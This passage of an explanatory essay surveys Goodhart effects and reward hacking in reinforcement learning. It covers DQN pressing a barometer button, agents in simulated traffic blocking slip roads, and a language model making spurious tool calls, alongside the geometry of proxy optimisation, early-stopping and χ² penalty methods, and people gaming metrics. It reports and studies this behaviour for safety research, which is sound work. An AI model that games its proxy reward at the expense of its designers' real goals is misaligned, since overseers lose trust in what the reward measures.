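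A model that learns by imitation can make the same mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box always holds the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. In effect, it treats its own guess as evidence, as if the expert had made the choice. The paper proposes treating the model's own actions as interventions, which give no evidence of where the prize was beforehand.

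Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart effects into three types, according to where the decision-maker intervenes:

- Metric manipulation: the dog's button press is an example.
- Intermediary intervention: the decision-maker acts on something between the goal and the metric. If the goal were high pressure itself, squeezing the capsule that moves the barometer's needle would be an example.
- Shared-cause intervention: the decision-maker acts on something that influences both the goal and the metric, as the dog would if it could raise the air pressure.

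A shared-cause intervention can be a very good idea. If the dog could keep the pressure high, the sun would shine nine times out of ten, and a walk without a coat would earn 6.4 on average. But the barometer would no longer help predict the weather, because with the pressure fixed, the barometer reading and the weather would vary only through unrelated errors. This counts as a Goodhart effect even though the dog is better off, but it matters only if somebody keeps relying on the barometer.

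The type of Goodhart effect also depends on who is using the metric. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes pupils' grades. This is a causal effect if the teacher uses the grades to improve learning, but an adversarial one if someone else uses them to judge the teacher. The dog misleads only itself, as does a company that notices satisfied users return often and sends notifications to bring everyone back.

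### What the two algorithms learned

Ashton tried two well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, using the default settings of a public software library. DQN (deep Q-network), known for learning to play Atari video games, estimates how much total reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy directly. It also learns to estimate how much reward to expect, and uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. Ashton trained each algorithm ten times with the pressure visible and ten times with it hidden. Each run lasted 20,000 episodes for A2C and 100,000 for DQN, which learns more slowly.

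When the pressure was visible, DQN learned the best strategy, waiting for high pressure, in all ten runs. Its average reward was 5.39, close to the 5.4 expected from that strategy. A2C learned the same strategy in seven runs and learned to dress by the barometer in the other three, averaging 4.80 overall. DQN was therefore able to learn a task of this size.

With the pressure hidden, the ranking reversed. A2C learned to wait for a high reading in all ten runs and averaged 4.15, against 4.12 by hand. DQN learned to press the button in all ten and averaged 2.05, against 2.06 by hand. (One caption in the paper calls dressing by the barometer the optimal strategy, but this is a slip, as the paper's text and the arithmetic both show.)

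In the second experiment, the pressure stayed the same from one step to the next with a probability of 0.75. This made waiting for a change less attractive and made the current weather a useful clue, because it reflected the pressure one step earlier. With the pressure visible, both algorithms learned to dress by it at once and earned about 4.6. With the pressure hidden, A2C averaged 3.58 and found the best strategy in all ten runs, which was to dress by the barometer but wait a step if the reading was low while the sun was out.

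DQN averaged only 0.87. In eight runs it pressed the button at every low reading, and in the other two it pressed unless the barometer read high and the sun was shining. The button does more damage here than in the first experiment because low pressure tends to persist. A dog that presses after a low reading and then leaves without a coat gets rained on 66 per cent of the time. A fixed rule of pressing at every low reading scores about 0.78, while simply dressing by the barometer still scores 3.48.

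### Why DQN pressed the button

DQN is an off-policy method, so it can learn about one policy, or way of acting, from experience it gathered while following another. It stores past steps in a replay memory and learns from random batches of them. Each stored step consists of an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. A2C is on-policy, so it learns only from recent experience gathered with its current policy.

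Ashton suspected that the replay memory mixes up honest and forced readings. A record that begins with a high reading doesn't show whether the dog had just pressed the button. Good walks after honest readings are therefore averaged with bad walks after forced ones, and the button gets part of the credit for the good walks. A2C might avoid this because its current policy is indirect evidence of where the readings came from. If that policy never presses the button, every high reading is honest.

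A rough calculation shows how the mixing could mislead DQN. If the dog begins by choosing among its four actions at random, 60 per cent of the high readings it sees are genuine and 40 per cent are forced, so leaving without a coat on a high reading earns 0.6 × 5.12, or 3.07, on average. DQN values an action at its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next observation (the discount is small enough to ignore here). After a low reading, it would therefore rank pressing, leaving with a coat and waiting in the reverse of their true order. Pressing always leads to a high reading, so it appears to be worth −1 + 3.07 = 2.07. Leaving with a coat is worth 1.84. Waiting leads to a high reading only half the time and appears to be worth 1.57.

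But the replay memory cannot be the whole explanation. If a learner values actions in this way, pressing looks better than waiting whenever a high reading looks better than a low one, because pressing guarantees the high reading and carries the same penalty as waiting. This is true whatever the size of the memory, and even without one. The memory may matter more for the choice between the button and the coat. Once the dog presses at every low reading, only half of the high readings on which it leaves are genuine. Pressing then appears worth 1.56, which is less than the coat. Old records from the random phase contain a larger share of genuine readings and could have kept the button attractive, but Ashton did not examine what the memory contained.

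The other possible explanation is how many steps of actual reward each algorithm counts before it relies on an estimate. DQN normally counts one. Standard A2C adds up several, and because the dog's episodes are short, these usually include the walk. The soaking that follows the button press then counts against it.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) studies this difference in general, not in the dog example. It compares a one-step estimate of future reward with a plain average of the rewards that actually followed. It proves that the two agree if the observations contain everything relevant to what happens next, and almost always disagree in a broad class of problems where something is hidden. For a dog that always presses at low readings, the one-step estimate of a press is 1.56 and the average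 is −1. An agent could therefore notice from its own experience that its observations leave something out. When Allen and colleagues trained agents with a memory to reduce the disagreement, the agents often did much better than otherwise similar ones, and never worse. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes a related pattern in older work, in which basic Q-learning, the method behind DQN, often did poorly on problems with hidden information, while methods aimed more directly at total reward often did well.

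Ashton's experiment cannot settle which explanation is right, because DQN and A2C differ in whether they use a memory, whether they are off-policy and how far they look ahead. Ashton did not test an on-policy algorithm that looks one step ahead or an off-policy one that uses the full rewards of each episode, which would help, and used only the default settings.

The dog's observations also left out its own last action. Had they included it, the dog could have distinguished forced readings from genuine ones. Ashton concedes that this might solve the problem, but argues that real problems almost always contain hidden variables, whose effects can last longer than any history a designer thinks to include. That is a fair point about real problems, but a weaker defence of this example, where the missing information was the dog's own action one step earlier.

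### When the on-policy method is the one that fails

Learning on-policy does not protect agents from causal errors in general, as Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits*. In one of their mazes, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. A trained agent always takes one route after green and another after purple, so once it is on a route it can forget the signal and go by its location. The researchers then added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one route onto the other. Agents trained with PPO, a popular on-policy algorithm related to A2C, went to the wrong goal, while DQN agents still did well.

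DQN had an advantage because its memory held 100,000 past steps, including many from before the agent had settled on its two routes, when location did not reveal the colour. When the researchers cut the memory to 10,000 steps, DQN began to fail on the ice as well. PPO stopped failing in this maze when they replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones, but the same kind of noise was not enough in another test environment.

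The two results are compatible, and neither kind of algorithm is safe in general, because the misleading correlations have different sources. In the maze, the agent's own habits create the correlation between location and colour, and a varied memory weakens it. In the barometer problem, the correlation exists before the dog acts, and the dog's action breaks it, so a varied memory mixes informative readings with uninformative ones.

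Such algorithms also differ in whether they learn from an action's estimated total reward or from its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average for that situation. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) explains that using the advantage gives more weight to rare situations, where a habit is most likely to go wrong. In three simple environments, agents trained on total reward failed when they left their usual paths, while agents trained on the advantage coped. A2C uses the advantage, which may be partly why it left the button alone. But PPO normally uses it too, so the advantage alone evidently doesn't prevent these errors.

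### Following a cue that somebody else can break

An agent can also go wrong by relying on an indicator without manipulating it. In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is nearly always at the same height as the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that a trained DQN agent easily beat this opponent but could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. The agent had been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

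Ordinary play would not have revealed this, because the agent's score was excellent. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, built a tool to recover the true causal rules of such games, but it relied on the same correlation. The rule it produced was that the opponent's paddle moves at the speed of the ball, when the program actually compares their positions and moves the paddle towards the ball. The simpler rule fitted nearly all the recorded play. To find the mistake, the researchers suggest changing the ball's speed themselves, instead of only observing it, and watching how the paddle responds.

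Learning from someone else's records adds another danger, since that person may have known more than the records show. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) had agents learn Pong from a skilled player's records, but hid the opponent from the agents. The skilled player hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so these shots looked far better in the records than they are. Standard DQN agents did not learn to play well. Their alternative, Causal DQN, assumes the worst about any action the skilled player did not take. It beat standard DQN in all twelve Atari games they altered in this way. However, assuming the worst can also lead an agent to reject good actions that the skilled player seldom tried.

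Language models trained to use tools can also pick up misleading cues. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematical ones, which usually call for running code. In one version, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a label from a web index. When the researchers then put the tag on school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 0.9 per cent when the same problems had no tag. A model trained without the tag searched on 1.5 per cent of the tagged problems.

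When mathematical questions in training carried tags that suggested programming, the tags had little effect on how often the model ran code for factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model had improved a lot at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics, so it had no successful habit to associate with the tag. Swapping the tags between the two sets of questions supported this explanation, but it remains tentative because the study covered only two kinds of task. If it is right, models may become more prone to such errors as they get better at using their tools.

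Most reinforcement learning systems still do not explicitly represent what causes what, according to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and this is the common background to these failures. Unlike a passive observer, these systems act on their surroundings and see the results. The barometer problem shows that this is not enough if the learner does not separate the results of its own interventions from its other data.

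### Whose reward is lost

Pressing the button resembles reward hacking because the dog interferes with an instrument instead of dealing with the weather, but it lowers the dog's own score. The dog is rewarded for exactly what the designer wants, a walk in the right clothes, and pressing the button earns it 2.06 points instead of 4.12. In reward hacking, the agent gets a high score while the designer loses out.

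Pressing the button could be the learner's mistake or the designer's, depending on the reward. Under Ashton's rewards, a more capable learner would stop pressing, and a record of its own last action would help the dog. Suppose instead that the designer wanted the dog to walk in the sun but gave it points for every high reading. Pressing the button would then be an excellent policy, and a more capable learner would only find it sooner. The designer would need to change the reward.

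Unnecessary web searches are an intermediate case. If the model ignores the results and still answers correctly, the search doesn't lower its reward, which depends only on the answer, but the operator still pays for the search. Yang and colleagues therefore deducted half a point from the reward for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, and the extra searches on tagged mathematics problems almost disappeared.

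## Why the true reward first rises and then falls in reinforcement learning

In Ashton's barometer problem, the learner behaved badly even though the reward was correct. When a competent learner trains on a proxy reward instead, the true reward often rises at first and then falls. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when they optimised language models against reward models.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this pattern with geometry. The true reward falls because limits on what an agent can do force it to change direction partway through training. Their explanation doesn't require noise in the proxy or cheating.

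### Policies as points

A reward function assigns points to each action in each situation, or state. To find out how much reward a policy earns, one can count how often it takes each action in each state. Rewards further in the future usually count for less, so an event t steps ahead gets a weight of γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The resulting list of weighted counts is the policy's occupancy measure:

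η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

Suppose a warehouse robot has only one state and can carry boxes, charge its battery or wait. With γ = 0.9, the weighted counts always add up to 10. A robot that always carries has the occupancy measure (10, 0, 0), and one that carries half the time and charges half the time has (5, 5, 0). If carrying earns 1 point, charging 0.2 and waiting nothing, the second robot's total reward is 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 6. The same calculation gives the total reward for any policy and reward function.

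Each policy is now a point in space. The robot's possible policies fill a triangle, with "always carry", "always charge" and "always wait" at the corners. With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-faced solid that may have thousands of dimensions. Its corners are policies that never act at random. Its faces exist because no count can fall below zero, so a policy on a face never takes some action in some state.

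In this space, a reward function can be drawn as an arrow pointing in the direction in which total reward rises fastest. Part of the arrow may have no effect on how policies are ranked. For example, an extra point for every action would raise every robot's total by 10 and leave the ranking unchanged. Karwowski and colleagues remove any such part from the proxy and the true reward, then measure the angle between what is left of each. At 0° the two rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders. At 90°, moving in the proxy's direction leaves the true reward unchanged.

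### The turn at the boundary

Steepest ascent always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. From a point inside the polytope, it moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. The true reward may fall along this new direction.

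A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall. Suppose the proxy arrow points due east and the true reward arrow points 60° north of east, both with length 1. The agent starts at the origin. A straight boundary lies ahead, 1 unit from the origin at its closest point. Its normal, the line at right angles to it, points 30° north of east. If x is the distance east and y the distance north, the proxy is x and the true reward is 0.5x + 0.866y.

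Steepest ascent goes east and meets the boundary after 1.155 units. It then slides along the boundary, which runs 60° south of east, so each further unit takes it 0.5 east and 0.866 south. The table also gives the result for two other positions of the true reward:

| Position | Proxy | True reward 60° north of the proxy | True reward 20° north | True reward 60° south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
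| At the boundary | 1.155 | 0.577 | 1.085 | 0.577 |
| One unit along it | 1.655 | 0.077 | 1.259 | 1.577 |

When the true reward lies 60° to the north, the agent loses most of the true reward it had gained, while the proxy keeps rising. At 20° the true reward also keeps rising, but more slowly. The dividing line is 30°, the angle between the proxy and the normal. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that, in general, the true reward can start to fall at a boundary only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the proxy's angle to the normal. This condition is not sufficient, because when the true reward lies 60° to the south, the turn takes the agent straight towards it.

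Both rewards are linear functions of position throughout, unlike the earlier example, in which the metric's relationship with the goal bends at high values. The agent reaches the boundary when it has stopped taking some action entirely. Until then, it could raise the proxy by doing less of that action. Afterwards, it can raise the proxy only through other changes, which match the proxy's direction less well and may lower the true reward.

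A full training run can meet many boundaries. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent, so each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction. More optimisation pressure therefore makes a fall in the true reward more likely. In two dimensions, a true reward that has begun to fall keeps falling, but with more dimensions it can recover after a later turn.

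This explanation assumes that real training roughly follows steepest ascent. Karwowski and colleagues expect it to, because most training methods also climb by small steps. The assumption is less certain for neural networks because the steepest change to a network's internal settings may not produce the steepest change in occupancy.

### How often the true reward fell

To find out how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues built thousands of small artificial environments of four kinds:

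- Grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, on which the agent moves between neighbouring squares.
- Grids with a cliff along the bottom, where an agent next to the edge falls off half the time.
- Environments with 2 to 512 states and random transitions between them.
- Branching trees, in which each action leads to a different branch.

In each environment they drew two reward functions at random and set between 10 and 90 per cent of the values to zero. They used one as the true reward and blended it with the other in ten proportions to make proxies, which ranged from very close to the true reward to almost unrelated to it.

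The experiments varied optimisation pressure in two ways. One method calculated the best policy for the proxy plus a bonus for acting randomly, then shrank the bonus. The other chose actions at random but increasingly favoured those with a higher estimated value. Counting each proxy once per method gave 30,400 data points, and the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3 per cent of them.

Karwowski and colleagues call the effect "common (albeit not universal)", which is fair. The figure depends on their mix of environments and proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often commercial systems go wrong. It also counts very small drops. They measured the drop as the peak true reward minus the final one, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best. An appendix reverses the subtraction, which would make every drop negative. In follow-up experiments, the average drop was below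 0.03, including cases with no drop.

Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, as the geometry predicts, and closer proxies tended to peak later. But the angle between the proxy and the true reward explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in the size of the drop. This also fits the geometry, because the outcome depends on where the boundaries lie and on which side of the proxy the true reward is. Agents that gave little weight to the future had slightly smaller drops. The number of states made no detectable difference, so there is no sign that the problem disappears in larger environments, at least up to the modest sizes tested.

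### When to stop

Someone who knew where the true reward lay could simply train on it. Karwowski and colleagues assume less, namely that the developer knows only that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. Their rule is to stop as soon as

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy

where distance is the length of the step in occupancy space and the size of the proxy is the length of its arrow. The reasoning is short. Suppose the next step makes an angle ψ with the proxy. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of ψ + θ from the step, and the step lowers it if ψ + θ is more than 90°. The proxy gain per unit of distance is the proxy's size times cos ψ, and cos ψ is less than sin θ exactly when ψ + θ is more than 90°.

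In the flat example with θ = 60°, the threshold is 0.866. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary, so training continues. It would gain only 0.5 along the boundary, so training stops when it reaches the boundary. The true reward there is 0.577, its highest value on this path. With θ = 20°, the threshold is 0.342, and training correctly continues.

The rule is better taken from the theorem than from the paper's pseudocode, which reverses the inequality and so continues only while the gain is below the threshold. The theorem also allows θ up to 180°, but the rule works only up to 90°. Beyond that, sin θ decreases, so the formula would permit more optimisation as the proxy gets worse.

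In every experiment, the rule prevented a drop in true reward, but stopping early also lost much of the true reward that fully optimising the proxy would have achieved. The table shows the share lost, with both figures where the two ways of applying pressure gave different results.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
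| Grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid with a penalty for leaving a path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The losses are large because the rule guards against the worst true reward within the angle, which is usually not the actual one. If the true reward lies 60° south of the proxy, the rule stops training at the same boundary and gives up a gain of 1 for every further unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues note that just past the stopping point, almost every possible true reward would still be rising. Even among the cases with a drop, their fitted line implies that early stopping helped on average only if it averted a drop of more than about 0.21. The rule therefore suits a developer for whom any decline would be very serious, but makes little sense for one who just wants a good average result.

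It also needs a reliable bound on θ. If the developer sets the bound too low, the guarantee no longer holds. With a bound of 20° and an actual angle of 60°, training in the flat example would continue past the boundary and lose the gain. If the bound is too high, training may stop too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from a sample of expensive expert judgements.

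Estimating the angle by reading through the reward values is risky, because a small error can matter a great deal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with an intermediate step and a final goal worth M points. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives just M/20 points for being at the intermediate step, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever, because collecting M/20 at every moment gives a higher average than occasionally reaching the goal.

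Karwowski and colleagues also suggested a less wasteful way to use the rule. When training reaches the threshold, the developer could gather more information about the true reward, improve the proxy, lower the bound on θ and resume training. They proved that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the improved proxies get arbitrarily close to that reward.

### Proxies that can never mislead

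*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a proxy is safe under any amount of optimisation. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A scores higher than B on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is really worth 1 point. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. Any combination that scores higher on this proxy includes at least one more of those two rooms, so its true value is no lower even if it leaves out the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two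 rooms, which is really worth twice as much.

A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences in value. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5.

Even the good proxies fail once the robot may act at random. For example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen wrongly ranks a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic above one that always cleans the kitchen. The first robot averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while the second scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

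Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. If the two arrows point in different directions, some step raises one reward and lowers the other, and from a point inside the polytope a small step in any direction is possible. In the flat example, a step almost due south but slightly to the east raises the proxy a little and lowers the true reward a lot.

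Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those with almost no randomness, doesn't make a useful unhackable proxy possible, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite list of policies, but this doesn't help much with language models, because training can adjust their probabilities by any small amount.

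The result shows that a bad step exists, not that training would take it. Almost every proxy in Karwowski's experiments was hackable in this sense, yet in about four cases out of five the true reward never dropped. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only problem is some excellent behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and that training would probably never discover. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. Still, the result means that a developer can't make a proxy safe merely by making it a simpler version of the true reward. The developer has to limit either the policies the agent can reach or how hard it optimises.

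### Leaving something out

Many proxies fail because they leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm this can do. In its model, a person's utility depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The agent optimises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

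Their main example is a content platform whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and quality are easier to measure, so the proxy includes only those two. Suppose the platform starts with 2 units of each of them and 6.78 units of each of the others. Optimisation then produces these results:

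| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the platform gives up a little diversity and wellbeing for a lot of revenue and quality, so the true reward rises. The ratio of gains to losses steadily worsens, and after the halfway point each further step loses more than it gains, so the true reward falls. The proxy was a sensible choice at the start, when revenue and quality were scarce, but the designer kept it for too long.

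Utility in this example falls only to 14.1, because the agent gains nothing by pushing diversity and wellbeing below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers worse cases, in which lowering an attribute always frees some resources, however low the attribute already is, and any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising the proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In Karwowski's model the harm is always limited, because the polytope is bounded.

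One remedy is to stop the agent from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the agent has to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most. In the example, the designer would switch to diversity and wellbeing once these became the scarcer pair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular updates lead to steady improvement, as long as the agent moves slowly enough between them and never destroys anything without gaining something in return. If the agent could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe choice would be to switch the agent off at once.

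*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the agent's capability. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But with suitable limits on the agent's capabilities, some proxy leads to better results than the present situation, even if it carries very little information. This result, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", guarantees only that such limits and such a proxy exist, so the developer still has to find them.

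### Judging a proxy by ordinary behaviour

The angle in Karwowski's rule depends on every state the agent could reach, including many that nobody has observed. Developers usually know much more about ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore judge a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call it reward hacking only if an agent trained on a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

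This definition is less strict than Karwowski's measure of a drop. In the flat example, the true reward falls sharply, from 0.577 to 0.077, but is still above its starting value. If the starting point is the base policy, no hacking has occurred yet, though it would if the agent went a little further along the boundary.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Suppose both rewards are in standard units, so that each has a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Then

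true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the base policy's. If the new policy stops doing half of what the base policy did and does the rest twice as often, χ² is 1. The formula comes from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy at a given χ² can raise the average error by at most √χ², so any proxy gain that the error can't account for must come from the true reward.

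For example, if the correlation is 0.9, √(1 − r²) is 0.436. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations at a χ² of 1 must then raise the true reward by at least 0.4 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise.

This guarantee is closely related to Karwowski's stopping rule. A correlation r is the cosine of an angle θ, so √(1 − r²) is sin θ, and the guarantee holds as long as the proxy gain per unit of distance from the base policy exceeds sin θ. However, this condition applies to the whole distance from the start, not to the latest step, so it allows the true reward to decline from its peak. At the end of the flat example, the agent has gained 1.655 on the proxy at a straight-line distance of 1.868. The ratio, 0.886, is just above the threshold of 0.866, and the true reward is indeed just above its starting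 value. The two results also measure distance differently. Under χ², a small increase in something the base policy hardly ever did is a long move, and anything it never did is infinitely far away.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the formula to design a training method that subtracts a χ² penalty from the proxy reward. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions rather than occupancy. For chat models that give single answers, the two comparisons are equivalent, but in longer tasks they can differ a lot. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

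They tested the method on five tasks with imperfect proxies. In the traffic task, for example, the true reward was short journey times and the proxy was average speed. An agent trained on the proxy alone made its cars block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway could move freely while everyone behind them waited indefinitely. In the table, higher true rewards are better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
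|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent trained with the χ² penalty did better than its base policy, while every agent trained without a penalty did worse. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the penalised agents achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but in the pandemic task they achieved only about 11 per cent. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of decisions, and keeping the agent near its base policy could not correct that omission.

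The evidence for penalising occupancy instead of actions is fairly strong, since doing so helped in all four tasks where the two differ. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. For the chat model, the difference was smaller than the variation between KL training runs, and in the pandemic task the best result came from a KL penalty on the states visited. The table also makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, because it reports the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength that way. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests a strength based on r, and their method worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, but the developer would still need a way to obtain r.

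Later work builds on the same definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy, and proves that under its assumptions the corrected proxy is not hackable in Laidlaw's sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the proxy but trains the agent against a worst-case reward, which is recalculated as the agent's behaviour changes. It guarantees that training approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the worst case, but that point may still be some way from the best available policy.

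## How people respond when they are judged by a number

Teachers, police officers and borrowers have aims of their own, unlike an agent in a simulation, which pursues whatever reward its designer gives it. They often know which number will decide their pay, promotion or loan, and when they do, they optimise it themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result an adversarial Goodhart effect, although the people involved need not be hostile or even dishonest.

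Sometimes the person in charge creates the incentive, as in the doubtful story of the reward for dead cobras. In other cases nobody offers a reward, but someone takes advantage of knowing how a choice will be made. Suppose an employer hires the top scorers on a test, and a recruitment agency earns a fee from some of the candidates it puts forward. All the candidates are equally able, but some score above their ability and others below it. The agency puts forward equal numbers of fee-paying candidates who test well and non-paying candidates who test badly. Its list shows no favouritism, but the employer hires only people who pay the agency.

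### Four ways to raise a number

People can raise a number by falsifying the record, choosing easy cases, shifting effort towards whatever is measured, or changing the work itself. Campbell's paper has examples of all four. Much of this evidence, which he himself described as anecdotal, came second-hand from sociologists who had observed offices and police departments, so it is better at showing what can happen than how often it happens.

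The police departments in Campbell's account had to show a high clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the crime. Nobody else kept a list of complaints, so both practices were hard to detect. Campbell also cites studies of President Nixon's crackdown on crime, whose main effect seems to have been on the crime statistics, because police left crimes out or moved them into less serious categories.

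Falsification sometimes leaves traces that researchers can measure. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt detected cheating by Chicago teachers by looking for classes with suspicious strings of identical answers and sudden gains that vanished a year later. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study of a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported ownership by 16 per cent, to look poorer.

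People can improve their numbers without falsifying records by choosing which cases to take. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. A remedial teaching programme can instead admit only the pupils who scored lowest on a first test. Some of them just had a bad day, so the group's average will rise on the second test even if the teaching achieves nothing.

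The same statistical effect can make a policy look more effective than it is, even when nobody intends it. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), Campbell examined a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut, after which road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956. The governor took credit for saving 40 lives. But road deaths had reached a record high in 1955, and they usually fall after a record year even without a new policy. Campbell concluded that the crackdown probably saved some lives, but fewer than the governor claimed.

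Campbell's clearest case of shifted effort is Soviet factories. When planners judged a nail factory by the weight of its output, it made the largest nails, and when they judged it by the number of items, it made the smallest. When they used monetary value, factories kept making a single product to avoid stopping to retool. Each figure had summarised productivity well before it became a target. Once it was a target, factories overproduced some goods and underproduced others, even where the figures were accurate.

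The clearance rate also changed police work. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the rate. Jerome Skolnick, the sociologist who described this bargain, believed many of the confessions were false. If so, the burglar who confessed to the most crimes got the lightest punishment, and the police stopped looking for the people who had committed the other burglaries.

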